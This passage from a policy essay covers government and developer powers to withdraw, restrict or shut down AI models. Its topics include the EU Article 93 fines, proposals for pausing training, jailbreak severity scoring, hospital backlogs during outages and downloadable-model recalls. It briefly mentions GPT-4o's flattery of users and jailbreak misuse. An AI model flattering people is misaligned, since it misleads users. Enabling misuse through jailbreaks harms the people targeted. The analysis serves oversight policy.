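The EU has gone further. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can begin with a structured dialogue. A provider that refuses can be fined. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

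The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are finished products built on models. A withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, and a recall takes it out of service or disables it for those who already have it. If the Commission applies the same definitions to models, it can ask a developer to recall a downloadable model, but the developer could not fully comply. The Commission's capacity is also limited. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

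In its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposed that the US government be able to "block or deter the deployment" of models that could cause catastrophic harm. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, a confidential draft from the company set the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, a level few robotaxi faults would approach.

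In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, extended the idea to training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. This wait would restrict a developer's internal use of a model, which neither a sales ban nor a training ban would cover. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

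### Capture, and the opposite complaint

Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that in September Sacks had suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which set off that month's alarm about AI, was "orchestrated". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the suspicion that big companies want to block new competitors.

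Mandatory assessments and resident evaluators cost about the same whether a company has 200 customers or 200 million, so they favour large firms unless the law exempts small ones. The wait before using a new model for research has the opposite effect, because it holds back the company that has just pulled ahead more than any other. A power to block training could favour large or small firms, depending on who sets the threshold. Congress could reduce the risk of favouring large firms by writing the thresholds into law and keeping the affected companies out of individual decisions.

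Sacks would instead leave safety to developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's defence of the June order, in which the government overruled a developer's judgement about its own safeguards. Even without a standing law, the government intervened by confidential letter.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks Amodei is asking for far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and concludes, "You need to stop the car!" Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one it wants in law, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh noted in *AI* (2026).

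Even readers who don't accept the canyon scenario have reason to doubt that 14 days is enough. Waymo's school-bus fault first showed up 33 days after the date of the release that caused it, even with thousands of cars on the road. A 60-day wait would have lasted long enough to include that day. But what evaluators do during the wait matters more than its length, and a rare fault may not appear even in 90 days of ordinary use.

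Whether any of this becomes law is uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have joined calls for legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this obstacle as a reason to settle for light rules.

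### Responses short of a shutdown

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an AI version of the robotaxi regulator's smaller restrictions. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a released model could bar certain users, limit how many requests each user can send, remove a feature, forbid some uses or shut the model down. The paper recommends that developers prepare these steps before an incident and put them in customers' contracts, so that nobody is surprised when a feature disappears. It excludes downloadable models because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

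Companies have since used most of this range. OpenAI changed a system prompt before it rolled GPT-4o back. Anthropic blocked one kind of request to Fable and sent those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users still got answers, though of somewhat lower quality. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos model came back on 26 June, at first only for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

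Neither company had a public rule for how severe a fault must be to justify each step. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft one for jailbreaks. The rule would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

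By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same thing. A government using this scale would probably have asked for a new classifier and left the model running. The developer shouldn't do the scoring alone, since it loses money when the score is high. The scale also covers only deliberate misuse, so it wouldn't apply to GPT-4o's flattery, which needed no jailbreak, or to an agent that damages a customer's records by mistake.

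At the other extreme, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) examines what governments would need to halt dangerous AI development and use everywhere. Many of its measures involve tracking and controlling the specialised chips that large models run on. SB 1047 could have stopped downloaded copies only on rented machines, but control over the chips might also stop a large model running on its user's own hardware. That would be an enormous shutdown power with serious risks of abuse, and it would not stop a small model running on a laptop.

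### When a hospital or bank needs the model

Anthropic switched Fable off only three days after its public release, and the company's other models kept working. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable in that time, so the June order is weak evidence about what would happen if a model that hospitals had used for three years were suddenly switched off.

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors have to send 1,000 discharge letters a day. They can write 1,200 with a model's help but only 700 without it. If the model is unavailable for 18 days, about as long as Fable was, 5,400 letters pile up, and the doctors need another 27 days to clear them once it returns. If an older model lets them write 950 a day during the outage, the backlog reaches only 900 and takes less than five days to clear. Even a mediocre substitute prevents most of the harm, provided the hospital has already tested it on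 its own letters.

Switching to another AI model takes longer than it looks, because staff have to rewrite instructions, repeat safety checks and sometimes get new approvals. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, the Defense Department got six months to phase it out. Banks in the EU must already have exit plans for technology suppliers that support their critical functions. It would be sensible to ask hospitals and government offices for similar plans, and to make them test the substitute by sending it a small share of their real work every week, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

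The substitute may also be overloaded. If a developer with 40% of the market stops its service and all its customers move to the remaining companies, those companies face two-thirds more requests. They might have to serve hospitals before people who want help with a poem, and somebody should decide that order in advance. Even with enough capacity, a substitute that makes the same mistakes as the first model would be little help.

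Dependence also makes an off-switch harder to use, because officials will hesitate to stop a service that hospitals can't do without. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. That is reasonable, but a developer could use it as an excuse to keep a dangerous model running.

Exempting hospitals from every stop would be a mistake, because some faults are most dangerous there. If a model gets drug doses wrong, hospitals should lose access first. They can safely keep a model that is withdrawn from the public because criminals can use it to write attack code.

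### Which robotaxi lessons carry over

The lessons about shared software apply best to general AI models and agents. A bad update reaches every copy of a served model, a staged rollout misses problems that nobody measures, and a crude restriction can protect people while engineers look for a proper fix. The need for outside evidence may be even greater for chatbots than for robotaxis, because bystanders can film a robotaxi's mistakes, while a chatbot usually makes its mistakes in a private conversation.

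The advice about how to stop needs more adjustment. A chatbot that stops mid-sentence is a nuisance, so the developer of a served model can usually stop it sooner than Waymo can safely stop a car on a freeway. An abrupt stop is riskier when the model is running an agent or a hospital relies on it. Regulators also can't compare a defective model with its alternative the way they can compare a defective fleet with human drivers. Waymo has a crash rate per million miles, but there is no agreed measure of the harm a language model does per million conversations, or of what people would have done without it.

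California could bar Waymo from freeways without stopping its other rides because the company's permits cover particular places and road types. An AI law could similarly grant separate permissions for uses such as medical advice, cybersecurity work and unsupervised agents, but developers would then have to be able to tell these uses apart.

The lessons that depend on owning the vehicles don't hold for downloadable models. Waymo can call its cars back to a depot after finding a fault, and regulators can rely on that when they decide how much testing to require before deployment. The developer of a downloadable model can't recall it, so any authority that wants a say has to have it before the developer publishes the weights.
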